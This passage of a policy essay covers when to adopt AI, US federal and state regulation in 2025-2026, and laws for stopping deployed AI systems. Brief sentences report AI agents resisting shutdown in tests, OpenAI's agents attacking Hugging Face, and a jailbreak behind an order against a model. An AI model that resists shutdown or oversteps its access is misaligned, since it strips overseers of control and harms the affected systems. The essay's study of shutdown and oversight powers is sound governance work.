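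In the model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, partly because the damage is assumed to grow with the technology's abilities, as it might if better language models wrote better disinformation. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay forfeits a smaller share of the total. This result holds only when the damage in a sector would exceed the new technology's output there. When the damage is smaller, faster improvement justifies faster adoption, though it should still be gradual.

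In this model, unregulated companies would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, with one of the most harmful uses among the first. For example, a social media company might profit from AI that floods its site with disinformation. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a government can improve this outcome by barring the riskiest sectors from using the technology until a set date.

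The figures of 40 and 60 years are not forecasts. The 20% is the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, doubled to allow for lesser harms, and the two economists stress how uncertain all such numbers are. The direction of the result is more robust than the dates, but it depends on an assumption that Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, disputes.

### When only use reveals the harm

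In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and considers what happens if harm shows up only in real use. Gans assumes that if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering it in the first period equals x, the share of possible users who adopt it. If no harm appears, the probability of harm falls from μ to:

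μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + (1 − μ)]

If the chance of harm starts at 20%, a quiet period in which half of all schools used the tutor would reduce it to 11%. If no school used the tutor, the chance would stay at 20% however long the country waited, so the country would learn nothing about the risk from the delay.

If adoption is reversible, learning by use is always a reason to adopt faster. If it is irreversible, Gans finds that whether learning favors faster or slower adoption depends on what the government expected beforehand. A government that would have adopted AI anyway should slow down, since it may learn something that makes it regret full adoption. One that would have refused may have reason to allow some adoption, because favorable evidence could change its decision. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the research, describes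 the precautionary argument as "turned on its head". That description is fair for reversible adoption but too strong for irreversible adoption.

If schools cannot remove the tutor, introducing it in only some of them at first is still not quite worthwhile. Under Gans's assumption about discovery, the best such plan starts with 40% of schools and extends the tutor to the rest if no harm appears, but its expected value is −0.4. A similar plan would be barely worthwhile if the chance of harm were 19%.

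A small trial does much better if it is enough to show whether the tutor helps or harms. Suppose a tenth of schools try it. The first period is then worth -0.2 on average. The second is worth 8 from adopting a successful tutor everywhere, minus 1 for the risk that the trial schools are stuck with a harmful one. The total is 6.8, better than the 6 from adopting a removable tutor in every school at once.

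In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) accepts that AI's unintended consequences will probably be hard to reverse, and recommends small-scale experiments rather than a pause in development. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether to release an AI system immediately or test it in a controlled setting. After a test, the regulator would either release the system to the public or withdraw it. Both proposals require somebody to limit adoption at the start, so neither is a hands-off policy.

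Whether it is more realistic to learn about a harm before release or from public use depends on the harm. Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing the weights, but OpenAI could hardly have learned in a laboratory how attached people would become to GPT-4o. Gans expects pre-release tests to work best for things like drugs and buildings, and worst when AI changes how people behave. A social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short test but still have broad effects once millions of people use it.

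### The best case for restraint

A defender of restraint can accept all this and reply that waiting means losing benefits. If the tutor works, pupils lose 10 for each period of delay. For AI as a whole, Furman's *Regulating AI* cites estimates that it will raise productivity growth by 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year. In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the United States economy, the first year's gain alone would add $30 billion to $300 billion of output. The studies behind this range date from 2024, and AI has improved enormously since then, so delay may now mean losing more output.

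Acemoglu and Lensman's own illustration shows that caution would be immensely wasteful if no disaster was ever coming. In their faster-improvement case, the new technology would be about twice as productive as the old one after 40 years, yet by their condition some 70% of sectors should still not be using it.

Regulators' mistakes can also be hard to reverse. The newsletter post *The negative feedback loop that could "doom" AI* complains that legislators leave harmful laws in place for decades. Its main example is the US environmental review law that took effect in 1970, and it argues that the law's economic costs were obvious almost from the beginning. If legislatures rarely repeal laws, a strict AI law passed under uncertainty would also be hard to undo. This is a good objection to permanent rules but a weaker one to temporary rules. The Italian block on ChatGPT and the US order against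 Fable 5 each ended within weeks.

A national government might also wait and learn from other countries' experience without losing much. But Gans notes that if every country waits, there will be too little experience to learn from.

The most sophisticated argument against early restrictions comes from a second model, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024). It compares a ban on research, a ban on adoption, a tax, and liability, which makes companies pay for harm after it happens. In the model, scientists and companies choose between two versions of a technology, either of which may be harmful. The regulator can ban or tax a version only after evidence of harm appears. Under these assumptions, liability does at least as well as the tax, the tax does at least as well as a ban on adoption, and a ban on research does worst.

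Liability works well because a company that expects to pay for harm will consider dangers that nobody has yet proved. Bans can work poorly because they remove the reason to improve a harmful technology, and Gans assumes an improved version could be worth having despite the harm.

That assumption limits the finding to moderate harm, at most twice the benefit of the technology's first version. Gans says the case for bans is stronger when harm exceeds that limit, and a harmful tutor is far above it, with damage of 60 against a benefit of 10. Companies in the model can also switch technologies freely in every period, and Gans leaves irreversibility to future work. The finding therefore cannot support restraint on the grounds that AI is impossible to withdraw.

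Liability is also a form of regulation, because a government has to decide who is responsible for which harms and make them pay. The threat of liability is weaker against a company that would go bankrupt before paying. The model supports choosing rules that respond to evidence, which is not the same as making few rules.

### Gradual disempowerment

Both kinds of learning depend on harm eventually becoming visible. Some AI safety researchers worry about a harm that might never appear as a distinct event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control over their societies as they come to rely on AI, even if no AI system rebels or malfunctions.

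The argument starts from the claim that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because governments and companies need their work. Wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of US economic output for over a century, and much of what companies produce is for people who earned their money by working. Governments need taxpayers, officials who will carry out policies, and soldiers who will obey orders, so even a dictator has to keep some of these people content.

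If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most of this work, a company that insists on close human oversight would lose business to one that does not. Income would move from workers to the owners of AI, and governments would come to depend on taxing AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to those of oil-rich states, which can often ignore their citizens because they do not need to tax them. AI police and soldiers would also remove an old safeguard, people's ability to refuse orders.

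They consider the reply that one part of society could correct another. For instance, a government might tax AI companies and distribute the money. But people would then depend on the government for their income when it no longer depended on them for its revenue, and the companies could spend some of their growing wealth on lobbying against the tax.

Every AI system in this story might do exactly what its owner wanted, so there would be no accident to investigate and no defective product to recall. The early stages could even look like a boom. A government following Acemoglu and Lensman's model would then have a serious problem, because each prosperous year without a disaster would make it more confident and lead it to allow more adoption. Liability would not help much either, since no single company would have caused the harm.

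Kulveit and colleagues accept most of steps 1 to 3 of the argument for restraint. They expect AI to spread into nearly everything because it gives its users an advantage, and they describe the resulting loss of human influence as "effectively irreversible". They therefore conclude that societies should act while people still have influence. They concede that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for preventing the outcome. Their proposals include limits on AI's influence and stronger human control over institutions, but these are closer to a research agenda than a set of laws.

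### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in this scenario hardly react. The scenario's feedback loops all make matters worse, while in real societies people also resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička also doubts that the outcome would be global, because the United States, the European Union and China regulate AI differently and will probably adopt it at different speeds.

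This objection is a persuasive criticism of the smooth decline that the scenario describes, but it is less reassuring about the result. Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect, and expects that people whose jobs depend on AI may form a powerful bloc in its defence. Kulveit and colleagues consider protest, but think that governments with advanced AI might predict and suppress it. The objection also does not favour a hands-off policy. Regulation is one of the main ways societies resist a technology, so predicting resistance partly means predicting that governments will regulate.

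The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it first appears. Norway has earned huge oil revenues since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived. Established democracies might likewise survive losing revenue from wage taxes. People could also keep their purchasing power by owning shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that people could be well off and still have little say in what the economy is for.

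The paper's broadest weakness is that it describes mechanisms but offers little evidence of how strong they are. The Pentagon's removal of Claude partly fits the pattern, since rivals' AI replaced it, but human officials made and enforced that decision.

Better measurements would help settle the question. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. A government that collected these figures could notice a loss of human influence without waiting for a disaster, while it was still practical to withdraw AI from some of those roles.

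## The hands-off policy of the United States, 2025 to 2026

The United States chose a hands-off AI policy over early precautions when Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. On his first day, Trump cancelled President Biden's rule requiring AI companies to share their safety test results with officials (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The administration then tried repeatedly to stop the states from making their own rules, but Congress refused to help. By June 2026, the administration was itself restricting the release of new models.

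### The ten-year bar and the AI Action Plan

Congress has never passed a general law on AI, so many of the binding American rules come from the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have barred states and local governments from regulating AI for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort to pass the provision in the Senate, but the Senate voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove it, a margin StateScoop also reports. President Trump signed the bill without it on July 4, according to PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*.

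The senators were less united than the count suggests. Cruz also voted for removal, after a compromise collapsed, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the bar. But the bar's supporters gave up because they didn't have the votes.

Three weeks later, on July 23, the administration published its AI Action Plan, which instead recommended withholding federal AI funding from states with "burdensome" AI regulations. The plan's reason, quoted by MeriTalk, was that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The plan also recommended leaving states free to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation, but it did not specify which laws those were.

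### The executive order against state laws

Republican leaders in the House next tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill. On December 2, 2025, the majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The bill's text was released on December 7 without the ban. The next morning Trump promised an executive order creating "one rulebook", StateScoop reported.

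Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. A president cannot repeal a state's law, so the order relied on lawsuits and federal funding. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. It also directed officials to draft a national law that would override state rules, with some exceptions. Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions* lists these exceptions, which include child safety and the states' own use of AI.

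In July 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which existing federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

By then, Colorado had weakened its own law. The original, from 2024, was meant to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. The lawsuits may have contributed, though Colorado's legislators had been having doubts about the law for some time. But six months after Trump's order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state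 AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI.

### Preemption in Congress in December 2026

The Cruz and Scalise preemption proposals offered the states nothing in exchange for their powers. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes the defeat of both proposals to their lack of a meaningful federal standard.

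Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to supply one. Their draft Great American AI Act would have combined federal rules for developers with a three-year block on state laws about AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI called the draft a true compromise that everyone hates. It opposed the draft as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

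On July 23 the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. According to a *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), this provision is aimed at laws like the frontier model laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate the businesses that use AI, protect children and enforce laws that apply to everyone.

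Trahan published a revised outline on November 19 that would preserve more state power. Under what Trahan calls "floor preemption", the federal rules would be a minimum, and states could keep stricter ones. Someone would then have to decide whether a given state law is stricter, which is difficult when the law is, for example, tougher on audits but weaker on reporting.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempts the states' AI laws. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed when it ends in early January will have to be reintroduced in the next one, in which Democrats will hold the House majority. Trump can still veto any bill the new Congress passes.

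### Executive Order 14,409

While Congress argued about the states, the administration grew more worried about the models. Trump had planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21, 2026, but pulled back over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* recounts that some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new medicines. Trump signed a similar version on June 2.

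The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), attributes America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to regulate heavily, but acknowledges that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". Much of the order covers defensive measures, such as a clearinghouse in which the government and companies coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches.

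It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of new models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

A White House official later told Axios that the order bars mandatory licensing and clearance before release. The text is narrower, and provides only that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit. Another section leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. The order therefore neither created nor removed any power to block a release. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used its export powers to order Anthropic to bar foreigners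 from Fable 5.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI announced its most capable model yet, GPT-5.6 Sol, and two cheaper versions, but released them only to a small group of partners. The government had asked for the limited release after OpenAI showed officials its plans, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at around 20 organisations.

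OpenAI also had some reason of its own to release Sol slowly. In its tests, Sol could identify flaws in two web browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own, which left it below the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety policy treats as critical. The company conceded that such thresholds cannot capture every way someone might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for releasing Sol in phases. But it objected to making government access a permanent step, arguing that this would keep the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

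The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. General release followed on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. Because this was a delay in deployment, nobody lost a system they were already using, whereas Fable 5's customers did.

Accounts of the arrangement differed widely. OpenAI said it had shared its partners' names with the government. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved access customer by customer. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for the wide release, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said companies alone decide when to release their models.

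That is legally correct, since OpenAI had received no order. But Anthropic had also received only a request at first, and when it refused, it got a binding order within hours. OpenAI knew this, so it is hard to say how free it was to refuse.

### Whether restraint led to improvised intervention

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described the new arrangement in Fortune as an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from older legal powers. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan fear that, without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favour some companies over others.

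The underlying worry came from the models' hacking ability, not from the hands-off policy, and a government with detailed AI laws would have had the same worry in June. Officials had known about both companies' models before release. Their main problem was that they had no agreed way to decide which test results justify a delay, how long it may last, and what a company must do to end it.

Restraint therefore probably affected the form of the intervention much more than whether it happened. The administration had ruled out a licensing system, so it used a phone call, a letter under export law and a negotiated access list. OpenAI considered this a stopgap until the June order's framework was ready, which is a fair defence of the first few weeks. In September, though, Trahan was still calling federal AI governance "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for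 frontier AI bill in US House*). Trahan was promoting a rival approach, but the description fits the Fable 5 order well.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would replace some of this improvisation. The Commerce Secretary could restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a model on that ground. But an official who wanted to avoid the procedure might cite a different one, such as keeping technology from foreigners.

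### Four other reasons for restraint

Unlike Trump, who said "We can't stop it", most supporters of this policy have given reasons that do not depend on whether anyone can stop AI.

Many supporters of the hands-off policy argue that regulation costs too much. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Juan Londoño warns of an appetite for "heavy-handed" rules in the new Congress. He hopes the threat of a veto will produce light rules that address core concerns "without sacrificing AI innovation". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, estimated that a ten-year pause in state rules would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035, S&P Global reported. That estimate depends on an assumption about what the states would otherwise have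 done over the decade, which nobody knows. The association's members would also benefit from the pause.

How much a rule costs also depends on whom it covers. The FRONTIER Act applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers that have over $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, and only the very largest would have to pay for continuous outside assessment. A company that builds a product on someone else's model would generally have no duties under the act. Cost is a much stronger objection to laws like Colorado's original act, which covered many ordinary employers and lenders.

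A second reason is rivalry with China. Trump wanted fewer AI rules so that American companies could compete better, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Action Plan Proposes Defunding States With Regulations* (2025). This is a serious argument against rules that slow only American developers. But the rivalry supports some kinds of intervention just as readily. It has led the administration to restrict chip exports, and fear of Chinese access may have contributed to the order against Fable 5.

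Supporters of preemption add that state rules conflict. In November 2025 Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of a "patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The complaint is reasonable, since a developer might have to report the same accident to several states, each with its own deadline and definition of an accident. This supports a single set of rules, which could be strict or lenient. The ten-year bar would instead have ended the conflict by leaving most of the field without any AI-specific rules.

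Finally, some argue that existing law is enough for now. In 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period" in which governments would hold off on new AI regulation and rely on existing laws. Laws on fraud, discrimination and dangerous products do apply to companies that use AI, but existing law is sometimes applied to AI too late or too bluntly. The FTC used a general consumer law against Rite Aid's face recognition only after eight years of use, and the Commerce Department had to stretch export law to cover Fable 5.

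None of these four reasons depends on step 4 of the argument, the claim that attempts to halt AI fail. Evidence that governments can stop AI therefore does not refute most of the case for restraint, and critics have to answer its arguments about cost and rivalry.

Some of the reasons even conflict with step 4. Rules can sacrifice innovation only if they can slow AI down. A learning period makes sense only if governments can still act on what they learn. The Action Plan's phrase "early stage" also implies a later stage when rules are more appropriate.

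### Replies from critics, companies and voters

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, objects to the talk of inevitability itself. It argued in a 2023 report, *Confronting Tech Power*, that nothing about AI is inevitable, and that the public can control the technology's direction only once people stop equating it with progress. Talk of inevitability could plausibly discourage regulation, since a legislator who expects a law to fail has little reason to write it. But American legislators have shown little sign of discouragement. State legislatures kept passing AI laws after Trump's speech, and the new Congress is expected to try.

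Another reply is that common rules protect careful companies from less careful rivals, as in the two-firm example. Under the June order, for example, a developer that volunteers its model for 30 days of government testing gives competitors a month to release theirs. If every frontier developer had to do the same, the careful one would lose no time to American rivals, although it might still lose some to Chinese ones.

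Restraint also has little public support. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, and 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The gap is very large, though the 80% may include people who approved of "safety" without considering what they would give up for it.

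Politicians of both parties have taken a similar position when the states' powers were at stake. On June 16, 2026, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to drop preemption from the Obernolte-Trahan plan, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They had an obvious interest in keeping their authority, but they also warned that a freeze would limit what legislators could do while AI was advancing quickly.

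## Rules that would keep deployed AI stoppable

The 203 state legislators who wrote to Congress in June wanted to keep their legal power to act on AI. Some AI governance researchers add that such a power is of little use if nobody can carry out an order to stop an AI system, or if hospitals and banks cannot cope without the system. Both problems are easier to prevent than to fix. For example, a rule can require an insurer that still employs claims clerks to keep enough of them to process urgent claims by hand.

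Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* argues for early rules by comparing AI with plastics. Manufacturers had put plastic into packaging, medicine and transport long before scientists noticed debris in the Sargasso Sea in 1972, and by then removing it was extraordinarily complicated. The essay recommends deciding sector by sector where AI does more harm than good, while it is still spreading. Late action may be more feasible than the comparison suggests, since Congress banned plastic microbeads from some cosmetics in 2015, when other ingredients could do the same job.

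### A 2023 plan for withdrawing models

In 2023 Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams published *Deployment Corrections*, an early plan for what an AI company should do if a model proves dangerous after release. They borrowed from cybersecurity, where companies prepare for break-ins. Shutting the model down is the most drastic correction. A company could first bar certain users, limit how many requests each user can send, switch off a feature or forbid a use.

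Under the plan, each company would keep control over access to its models, have a team ready, and make clear to customers in advance that it may restrict or withdraw a model. The plan covers only hosted models, where a company can enforce such restrictions.

Companies have since adopted parts of this approach. Providers of hosted models control access to them, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew Fable 5 in an evening. But Perez found no provision in the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI for halting a model already in use. The frameworks commit the companies only to delaying or withholding new models, or to halting development.

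Fallbacks are also partly in place, such as the older model to which Anthropic's apps switched Fable 5's users. There has been much less progress in limiting how much critical services depend on AI. According to Perez, no law requires hospitals, banks or utilities to be able to keep essential services running without AI. American rules require emergency plans for hospitals and power grids, but those plans can still rely on AI. European financial law comes closer. Since January 2025, it has required banks and insurers to have exit plans for outside computing services that support critical functions. But a bank could plan to switch to another AI supplier, which would not help if that supplier used the same model. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that essential institutions may fail together when they share models or infrastructure.

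### The European "stop" button

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the best-known legal requirement for stopping AI. Its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a medical device. Article 14 requires the provider to give the people overseeing such a system a way to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. Under Article 26, a company using the system must suspend its own use if it has reason to think the system is risky even when used as instructed. Article 20 requires a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act.

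None of these three duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them until December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did so partly because technical standards weren't ready and national authorities were being set up late. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard for the Act only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

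The postponement also lets more systems avoid the rules. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling that type without complying, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring program launched in November 2027 might never need a stop button, which gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline. The exemption may not last long for software that changes often, but it applies to the systems that businesses will have had the most time to build on.

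National authorities have had some powers to act since August 2, 2026, when Articles 79 to 82 of the EU AI Act began to apply. If a risky system breaks the Act, an authority can give the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company fails to act, the authority can restrict or recall the system. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) points out that, in practice, enforcement can begin only where a country has set up its authority. Article 79 will probably be of limited use until December 2027, because an authority cannot fault a hiring program for breaking rules that do not yet apply to it.

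The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also require a company to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a recall could not retrieve downloaded copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Perez's main criticism is that no public authority can order anyone to press the stop button. The Act defines a recall broadly enough to include disabling a system that customers already have, so an authority may be able to get much the same result by ordering a recall, but more slowly. The Act's reporting deadlines are also long for an emergency. A provider generally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died.

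### South Korea's emergency shutdown

South Korean officials can demand an emergency shutdown, but no law requires companies to build the means to carry one out. Under a provision from 2020, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user of AI to activate a shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has a good reason not to. But the science ministry can only recommend that companies build in a shutdown function.

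Perez doubts that this arrangement would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government and no agency is responsible for preparing to use it. South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how a shutdown function might work but does not require one either.

### Two American bills

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". That meant stopping training, the model itself and every modified version under the developer's control. Developers would have had to say in advance when they would do this and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings.

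Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Developers would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off customers' access, block a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down.

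The government could issue an order under the bill after a loss of control over an AI system, or after unintended conduct by the system caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. These triggers make the power harder to misuse, but they also mean that the government could not act under the bill until control had failed or the damage was done. The June order against Fable 5 probably would not have qualified, because it rested on a reported jailbreak.

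The bill had not become law by early October and will lapse with the present Congress if it does not pass.

### What forty laws, standards and policies require

Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping AI: the EU's AI Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean laws, one Vietnamese law and one Californian law.

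Some of the seven are narrow. California's law, for instance, concerns labels that identify AI-generated content. If a customer has altered a licensed system so that it can no longer add these labels, the provider must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else. Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete of the national ones. It requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also require a suspension.

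None of the seven laws fully specifies who coordinates a stop involving several companies, what those companies must preserve, or when the system may run again. The laws have no equivalent of the FAA's list of work that each Boeing 737 MAX needed before it could fly again.

The survey makes stopping powers look somewhat rarer than they are. Thirteen of the forty instruments are American state laws about companion chatbots, which address much the same problem and don't require a stop. Counting them as one would raise the share with a binding requirement from under a fifth to a quarter. More importantly, Perez excluded laws that are not mainly about AI, such as vehicle codes, and authorities used laws of that kind to stop Fable 5, Cruise's taxis and, in Italy, ChatGPT. The survey is therefore good evidence that AI laws neglect stopping, but not that governments lack the power to order it.

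### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that a stop button is useful only as part of a wider system of rules and people. In February 2026 an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

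A law on stopping should, in Perez's view, answer four questions:

- **What can be stopped, and how?** An escalator can halt at once. A chemical plant has to shut down in a set order, because cutting the power abruptly could release toxic gas.
- **Who may order it?** Anyone may stop an escalator. In a Californian oil refinery, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but the operator in charge of the unit decides.
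- **What evidence is enough?** A trapped rider is plain to see, while a chemical plant relies on instruments and fixed safety limits.
- **Whose knowledge counts?** On a railway, passengers can raise the alarm, but between stations the driver decides where it is safe to stop.

AI laws are weakest on evidence and knowledge, which were also central to the dispute over Fable 5. The laws usually rely on what the AI company says about its own system. Under the EU's rules, a hospital that noticed a diagnostic system making dangerous mistakes could only suspend its own use and report the problem. It would have no say in whether other hospitals kept using the system. Hospitals usually cannot inspect the model they use. Airlines also depend on manufacturers, but they have their own engineers, and independent investigators examine crashes.

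### Perez's proposals

Perez would require every company that controls part of an AI system to keep the ability to halt its part, and to do so when an authority orders a stop. The companies would have to agree on a joint plan before deployment. In an emergency, the authority could also give orders to cloud providers and sites that host models. Each order would name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, and state what must happen before the activity can resume. The order would expire after a short period unless the authority showed it was still necessary.

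Several proposals would improve the evidence. Under EU rules, a company that discovers a serious incident must inform the provider first, but Perez wants it to inform the authority at the same time. The authority would have to investigate credible evidence from such a company and explain its decision by a deadline. Outside evaluators would have a legal right to inspect models and challenge the developer's findings.

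Other measures prepare for stops that fail or come too late. AI-controlled equipment would need a manual switch that anyone present could use. The law could require a delay before certain actions become final, so that someone could cancel a bank transfer or recover a deleted file. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum service during an interruption, such as assessing emergency patients or authorising payments.

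The minimum-service duty would do most to limit deployment momentum, because it would reduce the harm that a stop would cause. It is probably also one of the most expensive rules, since organisations would have to pay people to keep their skills in work that AI normally does. Perez does not estimate the cost, and leaves the level of service to separate rules for each sector.

### When a process spans several companies

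One objection to these rules is that stopping part of a system may not stop what the whole system is doing. AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks in several steps, often depend on several companies. Perez lists six places where someone could intervene, none of which is enough by itself.

| What someone halts | Who usually controls it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Other software carries out instructions already given |
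| Access to a tool | Company using the agent | The agent finds another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | That company or its cloud provider | The program starts again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program continues with requests already sent |
| The supply of chips | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use keep working |
| The electricity | Utility or data centre | Records are lost, and outside effects remain |

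Suppose a shop's AI agent begins ordering far too much stock. The model provider can block new instructions, but the shop still has to cancel the orders already placed, and its suppliers may have shipped some of them.

Voluntary cooperation has worked in comparable cases, but it is fragile. Security companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008. A participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything" because members would have quit. A joint plan with legal force would bind companies within one country, but not companies abroad.

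The objection is a good reason not to rely on a single switch, but a partial stop can still prevent most of the harm. People can also revoke the ordinary passwords and accounts an agent needs to act, whatever the model produces. Some agents have resisted shutdown in tests, so Perez wants these controls kept out of the agent's reach.

### When the stop does harm

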